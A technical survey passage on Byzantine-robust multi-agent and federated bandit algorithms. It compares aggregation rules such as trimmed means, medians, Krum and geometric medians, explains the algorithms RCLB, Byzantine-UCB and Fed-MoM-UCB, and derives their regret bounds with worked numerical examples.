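The table of trimming rules seems to contradict this, since at α = 0.1 trimming 20% allowed a smaller shift than trimming 10%, but the table and κ rest on different assumptions. κ covers honest reports of any shape, including cases where a few honest reports lie far to one side and heavy trimming discards them. If all honest agents pull the same arm equally often, their reports form a nearly symmetric cluster, and extra trimming does little harm beyond reducing efficiency. The main harm from overestimating α is then the wider radius. If the agents' rewards differ, κ is the better guide.

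In simulations, assuming the wrong share of corrupted data matters less than the theory suggests. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most estimators had nearly the same error across that range, though one got worse when the assumed share was too low. Overestimating the share is still safer, because a real attacker may choose worse corruptions than those simulated.

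Even a correct α for the whole group can be wrong for a particular round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the Byzantine share among the agents active at the time is what matters. If 20 of 100 agents are Byzantine and ten of the 100 are chosen at random for each round, a server that always trims two reports from each end would be exposed 32% of the time, because the round would include more than two Byzantine agents.

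Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, offer a way to estimate a mean without knowing α:

1. Run the rule for a series of assumed shares, from the largest it can tolerate down to nearly zero.
2. Around each result, draw the interval that would contain the true mean if that assumed share were high enough.
3. Find the smallest assumed share for which its own interval and those of all larger shares have a point in common.
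4. Return such a point.

Every interval for a share of α or more contains the true mean, so these intervals all overlap and the search never stops above α. The returned point and the true mean therefore both lie in the interval for α, and the error is at most twice what it would be if α were known. No method can guarantee a smaller factor. The server must know how noisy the data are, because such a guarantee is provably impossible when α and the noise level are both unknown. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet this requirement because their standard deviation is at most 0.5.

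This gives the server a better estimate, but not the confidence radius that a bandit algorithm also needs. The guaranteed bound is twice an error that depends on α, which the server still doesn't know, so it can't compute a radius from that bound.

### False pull counts and impossible rewards

Giving more weight to agents that have pulled an arm more often favors better estimates, but a Byzantine agent can gain weight by exaggerating its pull count. A robust rule does not solve this problem by itself. For example, an agent with more than half the total weight determines a weighted median alone.

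This can happen even when the counts are true. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on medical data from small groups of hospitals. In a group of six skin clinics, one held 53.4% of the training images. When that clinic turned Byzantine, its attack cost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy under rules that relied on the weights, compared with 2 to 4 points under robust rules that counted each clinic once. (These figures exclude the loss of the clinic's honest data.)

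*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule called Weighted-Clique that uses the counts but limits them.

1. Lower the 2αM largest reported counts to the next largest.
2. Give each report a confidence interval based on its limited count.
3. Find the largest set of reports whose intervals all share a point.
4. Average that set, weighted by the limited counts.

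In the nine-agent example, the server would lower the four largest counts to the fifth largest, so two agents that each claim a million pulls would be treated as having 100. With equal counts, the error is of order α/√s + 1/√(sM), up to logarithmic factors. Honest agents with very large records also lose most of their advantage. The same work proves that this loss is unavoidable, because the server cannot distinguish a few honest agents with very many pulls from a few liars who claim as many.

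The simplest solution is for the server to tell every agent how often to pull each arm, which phased elimination allows, and to ignore reported counts. Without a server, agents may have to judge the reported counts on their own, and Hu and colleagues include a filter for this.

The server can also clip reported averages to the range from 0 to 1. A Byzantine fraction α can then move a plain average by at most α. This limit does not shrink with more pulls, so clipping is more useful as a backup to trimming, in case the server underestimates α. In the earlier case, where ten of 20 false reports survive trimming, they can lower the estimate for an arm worth 0.6 to about 0.52, but no further. If agents send total rewards and counts separately, the server should clip the ratio, since each number may look plausible even when the ratio is impossible.

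### Reports with many numbers

In a linear bandit, a report may be a list of d estimated weights. The server can take the median or trimmed mean of each weight separately, but Byzantine agents can then shift every weight slightly. If each shift is of order α/√s, the total distance is of order α√d/√s, which is ten times the individual shift when d = 100. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives this rate for the median and a weaker bound, αd/√s, for the trimmed mean, but recommends both for small d because they are simple and fast.

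The geometric median treats each list as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Moving a false report further out in the same direction hardly changes this location, just as making an extreme value more extreme doesn't change an ordinary median. There is no exact formula, but the server can get close by repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives more weight to reports nearer to the current estimate. The server does not need to know α to use this rule.

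Whether the geometric median is better than separate medians depends on how error is measured. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) measures error by distance and finds an extra factor of √d in its bound for separate medians but not for the geometric median. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that with squared distances, as in κ, a rule applied to each number separately keeps the coefficient it has for a single number. Both measures compare the error with the spread of honest reports, which grows like √d, so the error can grow with the number of features even when d doesn't appear in the bound.

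Krum scores each report by its mean squared distance to its M − f nearest reports (itself included) and returns the report with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages the m reports with the lowest scores, usually with m = M − f. When two of the nine agents falsely report 0, Krum returns 0.60. MultiKrum drops only the two false reports and also returns 0.60, a better result than any rule in the first table gives. If those two agents report 0.50 instead, Krum returns 0.56. MultiKrum then drops one false report and the honest 0.67, keeps the other false report, and returns 0.58, which is no better than the plain average. Classical analyses of Krum require at least 2f + 3 agents.

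The most recent theory of these two rules is by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, who give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as its largest possible κ over all honest and false reports. For 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, their formulas give:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
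| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

MultiKrum has the better guarantee, and practitioners prefer it, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that it is better in this case. MultiKrum's upper bound is also loose. It equals 1 when there are no Byzantine agents, even though MultiKrum is then the plain average and its true coefficient is 0. The exact coefficients of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median are still unknown.

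These results concern mean estimation and the gradients used to train models, not bandits, and they don't convert directly into a useful confidence radius. A κ of 2.62 allows an error of √2.62, or about 1.6 times the spread of honest reports. For a single arm, that spread is the standard error of one agent working alone, so agents using a radius based on this guarantee would have no reason to cooperate. The median's worst shift at the same α is only 0.14 times the spread, because that calculation assumes honest averages of the same arm are close to normally distributed.

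High-dimensional robust mean estimators apply similar knowledge to whole lists. Small lies in many features add up to a large shift only if they point in a common direction, which makes the reports vary unusually widely in that direction. A typical method finds the direction of greatest variance, removes or down-weights the reports furthest out along it, and repeats until the variance looks normal. Mitra and colleagues use an estimator whose error, in multiples of one agent's standard error per feature, is of order α√log(1/α) + √(d/M). With α = 0.1 and 100 features, the first term is 0.15, compared with α√d = 1 for separate medians. This method needs stronger assumptions. The relationship between the noise in different features must be known, and the regret guarantee holds only for α below about 0.28.

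Combining reports robustly also used to be slow, but *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a method whose running time is nearly proportional to the amount of data. It can be used without knowing the distribution of honest reports, provided that removing any small share of them would barely change their average.

A linear bandit often doesn't need such estimators. To choose an arm, the server needs only each arm's predicted reward, which is a single number, so it can take the median of the agents' predictions for that arm.

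## Running a server when arms share features

A server that runs a bandit algorithm has to decide which arms the agents explore and how to combine their reports. Mitra and colleagues' algorithm RCLB (robust collaborative phased elimination for linear bandits) does both and achieves regret of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT) per honest agent.

An arm with a vector a of d features has mean reward a·θ, the inner product of a with a vector θ of d unknown weights. For example, suppose people score restaurants from 0 to 1 for food and for quiet, and θ = (0.5, 0.4). Restaurant X has features (1, 0) and a mean reward of 0.5. Restaurant Y has features (0, 1) and a mean of 0.4. Restaurant Z has features (0.6, 0.6), so its mean is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54. An agent can find out that Z is the best of the three without eating there, because it can learn both weights from meals at X and Y.

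RCLB is for agents that share θ and a set of K arms. Each reward is the arm's mean plus normally distributed noise with variance 1.

### One phase of RCLB

Phase l aims to predict every surviving arm's mean to within about ε = 2^(−l).

1. The server decides what share of the pulls each surviving arm should get.
2. It sets the total number of pulls at about (d/ε²) log(1/p), where p is the chance of error it accepts for one arm in this phase. It divides them equally among the M agents, rounding up for each arm.
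3. Each agent makes its pulls, fits the d weights to its rewards by least squares, and sends them to the server.
4. For each surviving arm, the server computes the reward that each agent's weights predict and takes the median of the M predictions.
5. The server drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest, where γ = √2·C·(1 + α√M)·2^(−l) and C is a constant. The survivors go on to the next phase.

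In step 1, the server uses an approximate G-optimal design. A G-optimal design divides the pulls among the arms to minimize the largest variance among the predicted rewards. If arm a gets a share π(a) of n pulls, let V be the sum of π(a)·a·aᵀ over all arms. The variance of the predicted reward for arm b is then bᵀV⁻¹b/n. Giving half the pulls to X and half to Y makes this variance 2/n for X and Y and 1.44/n for Z, so Z needs no pulls. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the largest variance under an optimal design is exactly d/n, and some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 arms. With 1,000 arms and five features, the server therefore needs to explore at most 15 arms to get a largest variance of 5/n. If the agents pulled every arm equally often and ignored the features, the variance would be 1,000/n. RCLB accepts a design whose largest variance is at most twice the optimum.

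Step 4 protects the server from false reports. Suppose four honest agents and one Byzantine agent report these weights:

| | Reported weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent 1 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Honest agent 2 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Honest agent 3 | 0.50, 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Honest agent 4 | 0.54, 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Byzantine agent | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
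| Average | | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Median | | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The average puts X well ahead of Z, while the medians keep Z in front.

The phases grow quickly. With 50 arms, five features, 100 agents and a 1% chance of any failure, phase 1 needs about 300 pulls from the whole group, which rounds up to one pull per agent of each arm in the design. Phase 5 needs about 92,000 pulls, or 920 per agent. A million rounds take about ten phases, so each agent sends about ten lists of five weights. In general, the number of phases is of order log(MT).

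### How far false reports widen the threshold

Without Byzantine agents, the factor 1 + α√M in γ is 1. With them it can be much larger:

| α | M = 100 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 31 |

The factor contains √M because each agent makes only 1/M of the pulls, so the standard error of its own prediction is about √M times the group's target precision ε. Byzantine agents can shift the median by about α times that standard error, or α√M·ε.

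A factor of 2 delays the elimination of a bad arm by one phase, which quadruples the number of pulls. A factor of 4 delays it by two phases and multiplies the pulls by 16. An agent working alone would need about 100 times as many pulls as each member of an honest group of 100, so at α = 0.3 each member of the group still needs only about 16% of the solo number. With a factor of 31, each of 10,000 agents needs about 10% of the solo number, because a group that large starts from far fewer pulls per agent.

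A designer can't use the formula for γ as written, because Mitra and colleagues give no value for C. Their proof uses a single C for all α below one half, which can't be right near that limit. The median's worst shift in a very large group rises from 1.4α standard errors at α = 0.1 to 3.0α at α = 0.45, and it grows without bound as α approaches one half. So C has to depend on the largest α the designer wants to tolerate.

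The formula is too cautious in another respect, because the proof simplifies it by leaving out a division of α√M by √log(1/p). In phase 5 of the example, √log(1/p) is about 4.2, so keeping the division would reduce the factor for 100 agents and α = 0.1 from 2 to about 1.24.

The assumption of normal noise matters most in large groups. With 10,000 agents and a design that spreads the pulls equally over five arms, each agent pulls each arm only once in each of the first four phases. If the rewards are clicks, every report in those phases is based on only five values, each zero or one, and the median of such skewed data can be far from the mean. Starting with longer phases would be safer.

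### Where the regret bound comes from

The proof follows an arm through the phases.

1. All honest agents follow the same schedule, so their predictions for an arm are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on the true mean. With probability at least 1 − p, the median is therefore within γ of the true mean, even though a fraction α of the predictions are false.
2. The server drops the best arm only if another arm's median exceeds its median by more than 2γ. At least one of the two medians must then be off by more than γ, which is unlikely.
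3. For the same reason, an arm with a gap above 4γ almost certainly drops out. Since γ halves from one phase to the next, the arms that agents pull in phase l have gaps of at most 8γ.
4. An agent makes about (d/M)·4^l·log(1/p) pulls in phase l and loses at most 8γ on each. Its regret in that phase is therefore of order (d/M)(1 + α√M)·2^l·log(1/p).
5. This amount roughly doubles from phase to phase, so the last phase, L, accounts for about half the total. It has to fit into T rounds, which limits 2^L to about √(MT/(d log(1/p))). Putting this into step 4 gives (α + 1/√M)√(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

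Rounding up adds a few pulls per phase. These don't change the result as long as T is at least Md, which is a million rounds for 10,000 agents and 100 features.

This bound is for the worst-case gaps between arms. If the smallest gap is a fixed Δ, then by the same argument each agent needs about d(α + 1/√M)²/Δ² pulls, times a logarithmic factor, to eliminate every arm but the best. For 100 agents and α = 0.1, that is about 4% of the pulls an agent would need alone.

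In simulations with 50 arms, five features and 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, Mitra and colleagues found that RCLB had considerably lower regret than an agent working alone. When the server used averages and did not widen the threshold, regret grew in proportion to T.

### Why not estimate the weights first?

Mitra and colleagues examine two ways for the server to combine the reports into one robust estimate of θ and predict every arm's reward from it. They get a weaker bound for each, although this approach seems more natural.

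The server can apply a high-dimensional robust mean estimator to the agents' lists of weights. It first has to rescale the lists, because some combinations of weights may be much noisier than others. The estimator then controls the error in all d directions at once. Random errors in the separate weights add up, and the guarantee has to allow for an arm that points exactly along the combined error. RCLB avoids this worst case because it needs accurate predictions only for K known arms.

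The other way is to take the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm they pulled, and then fit the weights to these medians. This removes extreme reports, but small errors remain, and Byzantine agents can coordinate them across arms. Ordinary noise in different arms partly cancels out when the server fits the weights, but coordinated errors may not, so the proof has to assume that they all push the prediction the same way, which makes the bound larger. It is unclear whether such an attack exists, and a better proof might remove this increase.

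As multiples of the solo baseline √(dT), ignoring constants and most logarithms, the bounds at α = 0.1 are:

| Server's method | Bound | M = 100, d = 5 | M = 100, d = 100 | M = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median prediction for each arm (RCLB) | α + 1/√M | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Robust mean of the weights | α√log(1/α) + √(d/M) | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Median rewards, then one fit | √d·(α + 1/√M) | 0.45 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

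A value above 1 means the bound no longer shows any benefit from cooperation. With 100 features and 100 agents, both alternatives give values above 1.

RCLB's advantage depends on a finite list of arms, since its bound contains √log K. If the arms are continuous, the server can replace them with a fine grid, but log K then grows in proportion to d and the bound becomes (α + 1/√M)·d√T. The solo baseline is also d√T, so cooperation reduces the bound by the same factor as it does with a finite list.

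### Rewards that follow a curve

Click rates must stay between 0 and 1, but a linear function of the features can leave that range. A generalised linear bandit handles this by setting the mean reward to μ(a·θ), where μ is a known increasing function such as the logistic.

Medians of predictions are harder to justify here because an agent would have to solve a nonlinear equation to find its weights, and its predictions would no longer be normally distributed around the true mean. Mitra and colleagues therefore have each agent multiply each arm's vector by the rewards it received from that arm and send the sum. This sum is normally distributed whatever the curve. The server rescales the sums so that the noise is equal in every direction, combines them with a high-dimensional robust estimator, and then solves for θ. Elimination proceeds as before, with a different threshold.

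The regret is of order

(k₂/k₁) × (α√log(1/α) + √(d/M)) × √(dT),

where k₁ is the curve's smallest slope over the relevant range, counted as at most 1, and k₂ is its largest, counted as at least 1. Apart from this ratio, the bound is the one for the robust mean of the weights. The server has to estimate the whole vector, so 1/√M becomes √(d/M), and a group needs more agents than features before the bound shows any benefit.

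The result also requires α to be below (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28, and it requires a minimum number of agents that grows with log(KT). For 50 arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the minimum is 46 agents.

The ratio k₂/k₁ can be the largest factor in the bound. At a click rate of r, the slope of the logistic curve is r(1 − r), which is about 0.01 at 1%. If click rates range from 1% to 50%, the ratio is about 100, and a designer can use the bound to judge how regret grows but not how large it is. Mitra and colleagues name logistic regression as an application, but their theorem assumes normally distributed noise. The noise in a single click is not normal, though the noise in an agent's average over many clicks is close to it.

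### Features that change over time

On a news site, the headlines change through the day, and so does the best one to show. In a contextual bandit, every arm gets a new feature vector each round while θ stays the same. Phased elimination no longer works, because an arm that is poor now may be the best later.

Mitra and colleagues adapt the SupLinUCB algorithm. In each round, the server goes through stages until it has chosen an arm, with at most 14 stages per round in a million-round run.

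1. Start at stage s = 1 with all K arms.
2. Using only the past rounds stored under stage s, fit a set of weights to each agent's reported rewards. For each arm, take the median of the agents' predictions and compute a margin. The margin is proportional to α + 1/√M, up to a logarithm, and is larger when the stored rounds contain little information about the arm's current features.
3. If some arm's margin is above 2^(−s)/√M, choose that arm and store the round under stage s.
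4. If every margin is at most 1/√(MT), choose the arm with the highest median plus margin, and do not store the round.
5. Otherwise, drop each arm whose median plus margin is more than 2^(1−s)/√M below the highest, and repeat from step 2 with the next stage.

All agents then pull the chosen arm and report their rewards.

The proof depends on keeping the stages separate, even though each fit then uses only part of the data. If the server chose arms because their rewards happened to be high and then used the same rewards to fit the weights, the noise would no longer be independent from round to round. Instead, the server stores a round under a stage based on the round's features and margins, neither of which depends on the rewards already stored under that stage. The median therefore behaves as it does in RCLB, and the regret bound is again (α + 1/√M)√(dT), up to logarithmic factors, for α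 below one half.

This requires far more communication than RCLB. In a million rounds, 100 agents send 100 million rewards, compared with about 5,000 numbers for RCLB with five features. All agents must also see the same features in the same round, and Byzantine agents must have no influence on those features. These conditions suit a site that shows everyone the same headlines, but not one that personalises them for each reader.

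### When each agent has its own options

Jadbabaie and colleagues study recommendations on many users' devices, where each device has its own options in each round. Their algorithm, Byzantine-UCB, divides the T rounds into about √T episodes.

1. At the start of an episode, the server sends all agents its estimate of θ and a matrix that records how much the group has learned in each direction.
2. In each round, every agent pulls the arm with the highest predicted reward plus confidence radius among its own options.
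3. At the end of the episode, the agent sends two totals: the sum of a·aᵀ over the arms it pulled, which is a d × d matrix, and the sum of each arm's vector times its reward.
4. The server adds these to the agent's earlier totals. It takes the geometric median of the M matrices and that of the M vectors, adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the median matrix, and solves for θ.

With plain averages in step 4, this would be ridge regression, a regularised form of least squares, on the pooled data.

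The server sets the episode lengths in advance. Algorithms for honest groups often let agents decide when to report, which greatly reduces the number of reports needed, but a Byzantine agent could then report in every round.

The two approaches make different assumptions:

| | RCLB | RCLB with changing features | Byzantine-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | K fixed arms, the same for all agents | K arms with new features each round, the same for all agents | A separate set for each agent in each round, drawn from a common distribution |
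| Noise | Normal | Normal | Normal, or with tails at least as thin |
| Rewards that agents see | Always true | Always true | False in some rounds for up to a fraction α of agents |
| Who chooses the arm | Server | Server | Each agent |
| Reports per agent | Order log(MT) | T | Order √T |
| Regret per honest agent | (α + 1/√M)√(dT) | (α + 1/√M)√(dT) | d·T^(3/4) |
| Solo baseline with true rewards | √(dT) | √(dT) | d√T |

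Part of the difference in regret arises because Byzantine-UCB allows each agent an unlimited set of arms, which alone raises the solo baseline from √(dT) to d√T. The remaining factor of T^(1/4) comes from the point at which the server takes its medians.

In Byzantine-UCB, the server combines raw totals and then solves for the weights. After t rounds, the honest agents' totals differ by order √t through chance, and the geometric median can be that far from their average. This error could ruin the estimate if it lies in a direction where the group has little data. To prevent this, the server makes λ of order √T. A large λ pulls the estimated weights towards zero, so the confidence radius has to grow with √λ, or T^(1/4). In an honest group, the radius stays nearly constant and regret is of order √T. The larger radius raises regret to order T^(3/4).

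RCLB and its contextual version first solve for each agent's weights, then take medians of the predictions. The possible error in a prediction therefore shrinks as each agent gathers data about that arm. This order matters even when all agents have the same options, since Byzantine-UCB's bound is still T^(3/4) then. But RCLB's proof assumes that all honest agents' predictions for an arm have the same distribution, which isn't true when agents choose from different options. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can do better than T^(3/4) in their setting.

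Their bound is worse than the solo baseline. Over a million rounds, d·T^(3/4) is about 32 times d√T, so judging by the bounds, an agent that can trust its own rewards has no reason to join the group. But agents do have a reason to cooperate in this model, because an attacker can also falsify what some of them observe (third row of the table).

Jadbabaie and colleagues show with a small example that such an agent cannot learn alone. The agent chooses between −1 and 1 in every round, and θ is either 1 or −1. In a random half of the rounds, the attacker replaces the agent's reward with one generated from −θ. The agent sees the same mixture of rewards whichever value θ has, so it can do no better than guess. It loses about T/2 even if only the rounds without an attack count. The server's estimate lets the agent learn θ, because most other agents have true rewards.

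Whether the group gains overall depends on how many such agents there are. Ignoring constants, cooperation lowers the total regret once α exceeds d/T^(1/4). For five features, this threshold is about 0.16 over a million rounds and 0.05 over 100 million.

A designer who wants Byzantine-UCB's regret guarantee needs an upper bound on α, although Jadbabaie and colleagues describe the algorithm as agnostic to α. The geometric median works without α, but the values of λ and the confidence radius in their theorem both contain the factor (2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α). The regret bound grows with the square root of this factor, so overestimating α does not loosen it very much. Preparing for α = 0.45 instead of 0.1 slightly more than doubles it.

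If α is known and at most 1/4, the server can do better by averaging within groups before it takes the geometric median. It forms three times as many groups as there are Byzantine agents, so at least two-thirds of the groups contain no Byzantine agents. With five Byzantine agents among 100, it forms 15 groups of six or seven. The regret per agent is of order d^(3/2) × (α^(1/4)·T^(3/4) + √T), where the extra √d comes from noise that this variant adds for privacy.

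This improves less than it appears to, because the factor α^(1/4) is still 0.32 at α = 0.01. The √T term is larger only when α is below 1/T. Since even a single Byzantine agent makes α equal to 1/M, that would require more agents than rounds.

### Newer methods for difficult noise and corrupted rewards

No algorithm from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on these rates for linear bandits with Byzantine agents. Hu and colleagues handle Byzantine agents without a server, but only for arms without features. Several recent methods for related problems could help a designer, especially when RCLB's assumption of normal noise may not hold.

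*Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) also uses phased elimination and takes a median of predictions for each arm. It computes each prediction from a block of data, as in a median of means, so the noise only needs to have finite variance. The number of blocks must grow with log K for the medians of all arms to be accurate at once. A server with Byzantine agents could use groups of agents as blocks, though each false report would then corrupt the prediction of its whole group.

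*Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) allows noise with even more frequent extreme values. Its algorithm makes a robust estimate of each arm's reward separately, then chooses the weights that minimize the largest gap between predictions and estimates. The same step would suit an RCLB server that needs a single set of weights, for example to explain its choices. If every median is within γ of the truth, the true weights fit all the medians to within γ. The best-fitting weights fit at least as well, so their predictions are at most 2γ from the truth. Fitting weights this way therefore increases the error bound by a factor of 2 instead of √d.

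Other work concerns a single learner facing an attacker with a corruption budget C. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm that withstands both corruption and heavy-tailed noise. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, even when an adversary also changes θ from round to round. This matches the lower bound, so the effect of the number of features is known for corruption budgets, though it is still unknown for Byzantine agents.

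Algorithms for corruption budgets can't replace RCLB. *Federated Linear Bandits with Finite Adversarial Actions* (2023) gives one for many clients, with total regret of order √(dT) + dC, where d is the number of features, T is the total number of pulls by all clients, and C is the corruption budget. If a Byzantine agent's false reports count as corrupted rewards, ten agents that each falsify their rewards by 0.5 for 10,000 rounds require C to be 50,000. With five features, dC is 250,000, while 100 agents make a million pulls in that time. Both dC and the number of pulls grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee never becomes useful.

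## Working with clients whose rewards or arms differ

A median protects the server only if honest reports are close together. When honest clients have different rewards, one with unusual data can be indistinguishable from a Byzantine client.

Suppose 100 clients have shown two advertisements so often that their averages are exact. All of them report that visitors click on B 20% of the time. For A, 80 clients report 10% and the other 20 report 90%. If everyone is honest, A's average click rate is 26%, so A is the better advertisement. If the 20 are Byzantine, A's click rate is 10%, and B is better. The reports are the same in both cases, and further pulls won't change them. Taking the median gives 10% for A, which is correct only if the 20 clients are Byzantine.

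The server therefore needs either information about how honest clients differ or a goal other than finding one best arm for all clients.

### The arm that is best on average

A base station may need to find the radio channel that is free most often across its area. It cannot test channels away from its own site, so it relies on devices that each face different local conditions. Demirel and colleagues model such cases by giving every arm a global mean. A client's own mean for the arm is the global mean plus a fixed deviation of typical size σ_c, and each pull adds ordinary noise of size σ. The goal is to find the arm with the highest global mean, even if some clients would do better with another. The server must be given σ, σ_c and an upper bound on α, which has to be below one half.

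Their algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB, works as follows.

1. The server recruits M clients and chooses a group size g below 1/(2α), so that more than half the groups contain no Byzantine client.
2. In phase p, the clients pull every surviving arm until they have pulled it s(p) times in all. They report their averages.
3. The server divides the clients into groups at random and computes a median of means for each arm.
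4. It drops every arm whose median plus a confidence radius E is no higher than the best median minus E.
5. It stops when one arm is left or when E has fallen to β/4, where β is a gap the designer is willing to overlook. The clients then pull the surviving arms equally often.

Despite the name, the upper confidence bound only decides which arms to drop, and not which arm to pull next.

Here more pulls don't bring honest reports together, because each client's average converges to its own mean. Take four honest clients and one Byzantine client, again with exact averages:

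| | Honest reports | Byzantine report | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0.52, 0.58, 0.62, 0.68 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Channel B | 0.50, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 | 1 | 0.60 |

Arm A is better than arm B by 0.02 for every honest client, but the server ranks B first, and more pulls will not change that. If the honest clients all had the average values, 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B, the same false reports would have no effect.

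The confidence radius has to allow for this. With groups of equal size, it is

E = 2(σ/√s + σ_c) × √(q·ln 2/g), where q = (3 − 4αg)/(1 − 2αg).

Pulling more often shrinks σ/√s but leaves σ_c unchanged. An arm is certain to drop out only when its gap is at least 4E, so gaps below

ω = 8σ_c × √(q·ln 2/g)

may remain undetected forever. This is the error margin, and β has to be larger than it. An arm is "nearly optimal" in this setting if its gap is at most β.

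Larger groups average out more of the differences between clients, but a single Byzantine client then spoils more data. For α = 0.1, ten arms, a million rounds and a 0.1% chance of failure, the formulas give:

| Clients per group | Margin ω | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0σ_c | 52 |
| 2 | 9.0σ_c | 122 |
| 3 | 8.2σ_c | 222 |
| 4 | 8.8σ_c | 380 |

Groups of five are too large, because the Byzantine clients could corrupt half of the groups. Recruiting more clients than the table requires does not reduce the margin, since it adds groups without making them larger. Demirel and colleagues calculate a margin of about 14σ_c for α = 0.2 with their own choice of groups.

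The margin also slows learning about larger gaps. Suppose σ_c is 0.01, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the server uses groups of three, which makes ω 0.082. An arm with a gap of 0.2 then drops out after about 1,200 pulls per client, compared with 420 if all clients had the same means. An arm with a gap of 0.1 takes 49,000 pulls per client, compared with 1,700.

### How much of the margin is unavoidable

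Demirel and colleagues attribute ω, which they call the "unavoidable error margin", to the limit on group size. That explanation is incomplete, because adding groups makes their median less random, but adding clients cannot remove the shift that false reports cause. The argument with two indistinguishable worlds applies here too, with σ_c in place of the standard error of a client's average. If the deviations are normally distributed and α is 0.1, Byzantine clients can make a gap of about 0.14σ_c undetectable by any rule.

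Some margin is therefore unavoidable, but 8.2σ_c is almost 60 times as large, mostly because the radius is conservative. If the deviations are known to be close to normal, the server could base the radius on the median's worst shift instead, and with very many clients the margin would fall to about 0.6σ_c. The version published in 2025 uses a more fitting name, "discernibility margin".

A client that can pull arms itself may not need this guarantee. Its own comparison of two arms is typically off by only 1.4σ_c, so it would almost never prefer an arm that is 8.2σ_c worse. The guarantee is more useful to a server that cannot pull arms and does not know which clients to trust.

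### Regret measured against the margin

Fed-MoM-UCB cannot guarantee low regret in the usual sense, because it may never eliminate an arm slightly worse than the best. Demirel and colleagues therefore count, for each pull, only the part of the arm's gap that exceeds β, if any. They add a fixed penalty for every exchange between a client and the server. With high probability, the total is at most of order log T.

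The logarithm comes from the number of clients, which the server sets proportional to log T so that all its medians are reliable at once. Each client stops pulling a bad arm after a number of pulls that does not depend on T. The published version describes regret against nearly optimal arms as bounded over time.

Low regret by this measure does not imply low ordinary regret. Suppose β is 0.1 and three arms survive, with gaps of 0, 0.05 and 0.09. If each client pulls them equally often, it loses about 47,000 units of reward over a million rounds, and none of that loss counts toward the measure. Pulling only the survivor with the highest median would be safer, because its gap is at most 2E, which is β/2 or less by the time the algorithm stops.

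The schedule s(p) determines how often clients report. In the example with β = 0.1, the server may need 49,000 pulls of an arm from each client before it stops. If clients report after every ten pulls of each arm, that takes 4,900 reports. If the total number of pulls of each arm doubles each phase, it takes 16 reports, but a bad arm may get up to twice as many pulls as necessary. A single report at the end also works, but then the arm with a gap of 0.2 gets 49,000 pulls instead of 1,200.

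### When clients can pull only some arms

*Exploiting Heterogeneity in Robust Federated Best-Arm Identification* (Mitra, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) considers robots that search a large area for a chemical leak. Each robot can read only the sensors in its own part of the area and reports to a central controller. The sensors are the arms, and the one with the highest mean reading is closest to the leak. The task is to identify that sensor with high probability, using few pulls and messages. Regret would be a poor measure here because most robots can't pull the best arm even when they know which it is.

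If only one client can sample the best arm and that client is Byzantine, the honest clients cannot find out which arm is best. Several clients therefore have to share each set of arms. Mitra and colleagues allow at most f Byzantine clients in a group and require at least 3f + 1 members. Up to f members may never report, so the server can count on receiving only 2f + 1 reports, of which at least f + 1 are honest. If every client has to report, 2f + 1 members are enough.

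This condition must hold in every group, so a low overall α does not guarantee it. Suppose 40 clients include four Byzantine ones, and the server assigns them at random to ten groups of four. Each group can tolerate one Byzantine client, but the chance that some group gets two or more is 41%. With four groups of ten, each can tolerate three, and the chance that some group gets more is below 1%. However, each client then has to explore more arms, ten instead of four if there are 40 in total.

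All clients in a group see the same reward distributions, so honest clients agree once they have pulled their arms often enough. Before that, an honest client with few pulls may send a poor estimate that looks like a lie. Clients in the Robust Fed-SEL algorithm therefore finish exploring before they report.

1. Each client pulls all its arms in turn and drops those that fall clearly behind, until one is left. It reports the name of that arm, its average reward and the number of pulls.
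2. The server waits for 2f + 1 reports from each group. The arm that most of them name becomes the group's candidate, and the server ignores clients that named another arm.
3. From each remaining report, the server computes an upper and a lower limit for the candidate's mean. If it ignored v clients in step 2, it discards the f − v highest and f − v lowest upper limits and uses any one of the rest. It treats the lower limits in the same way.
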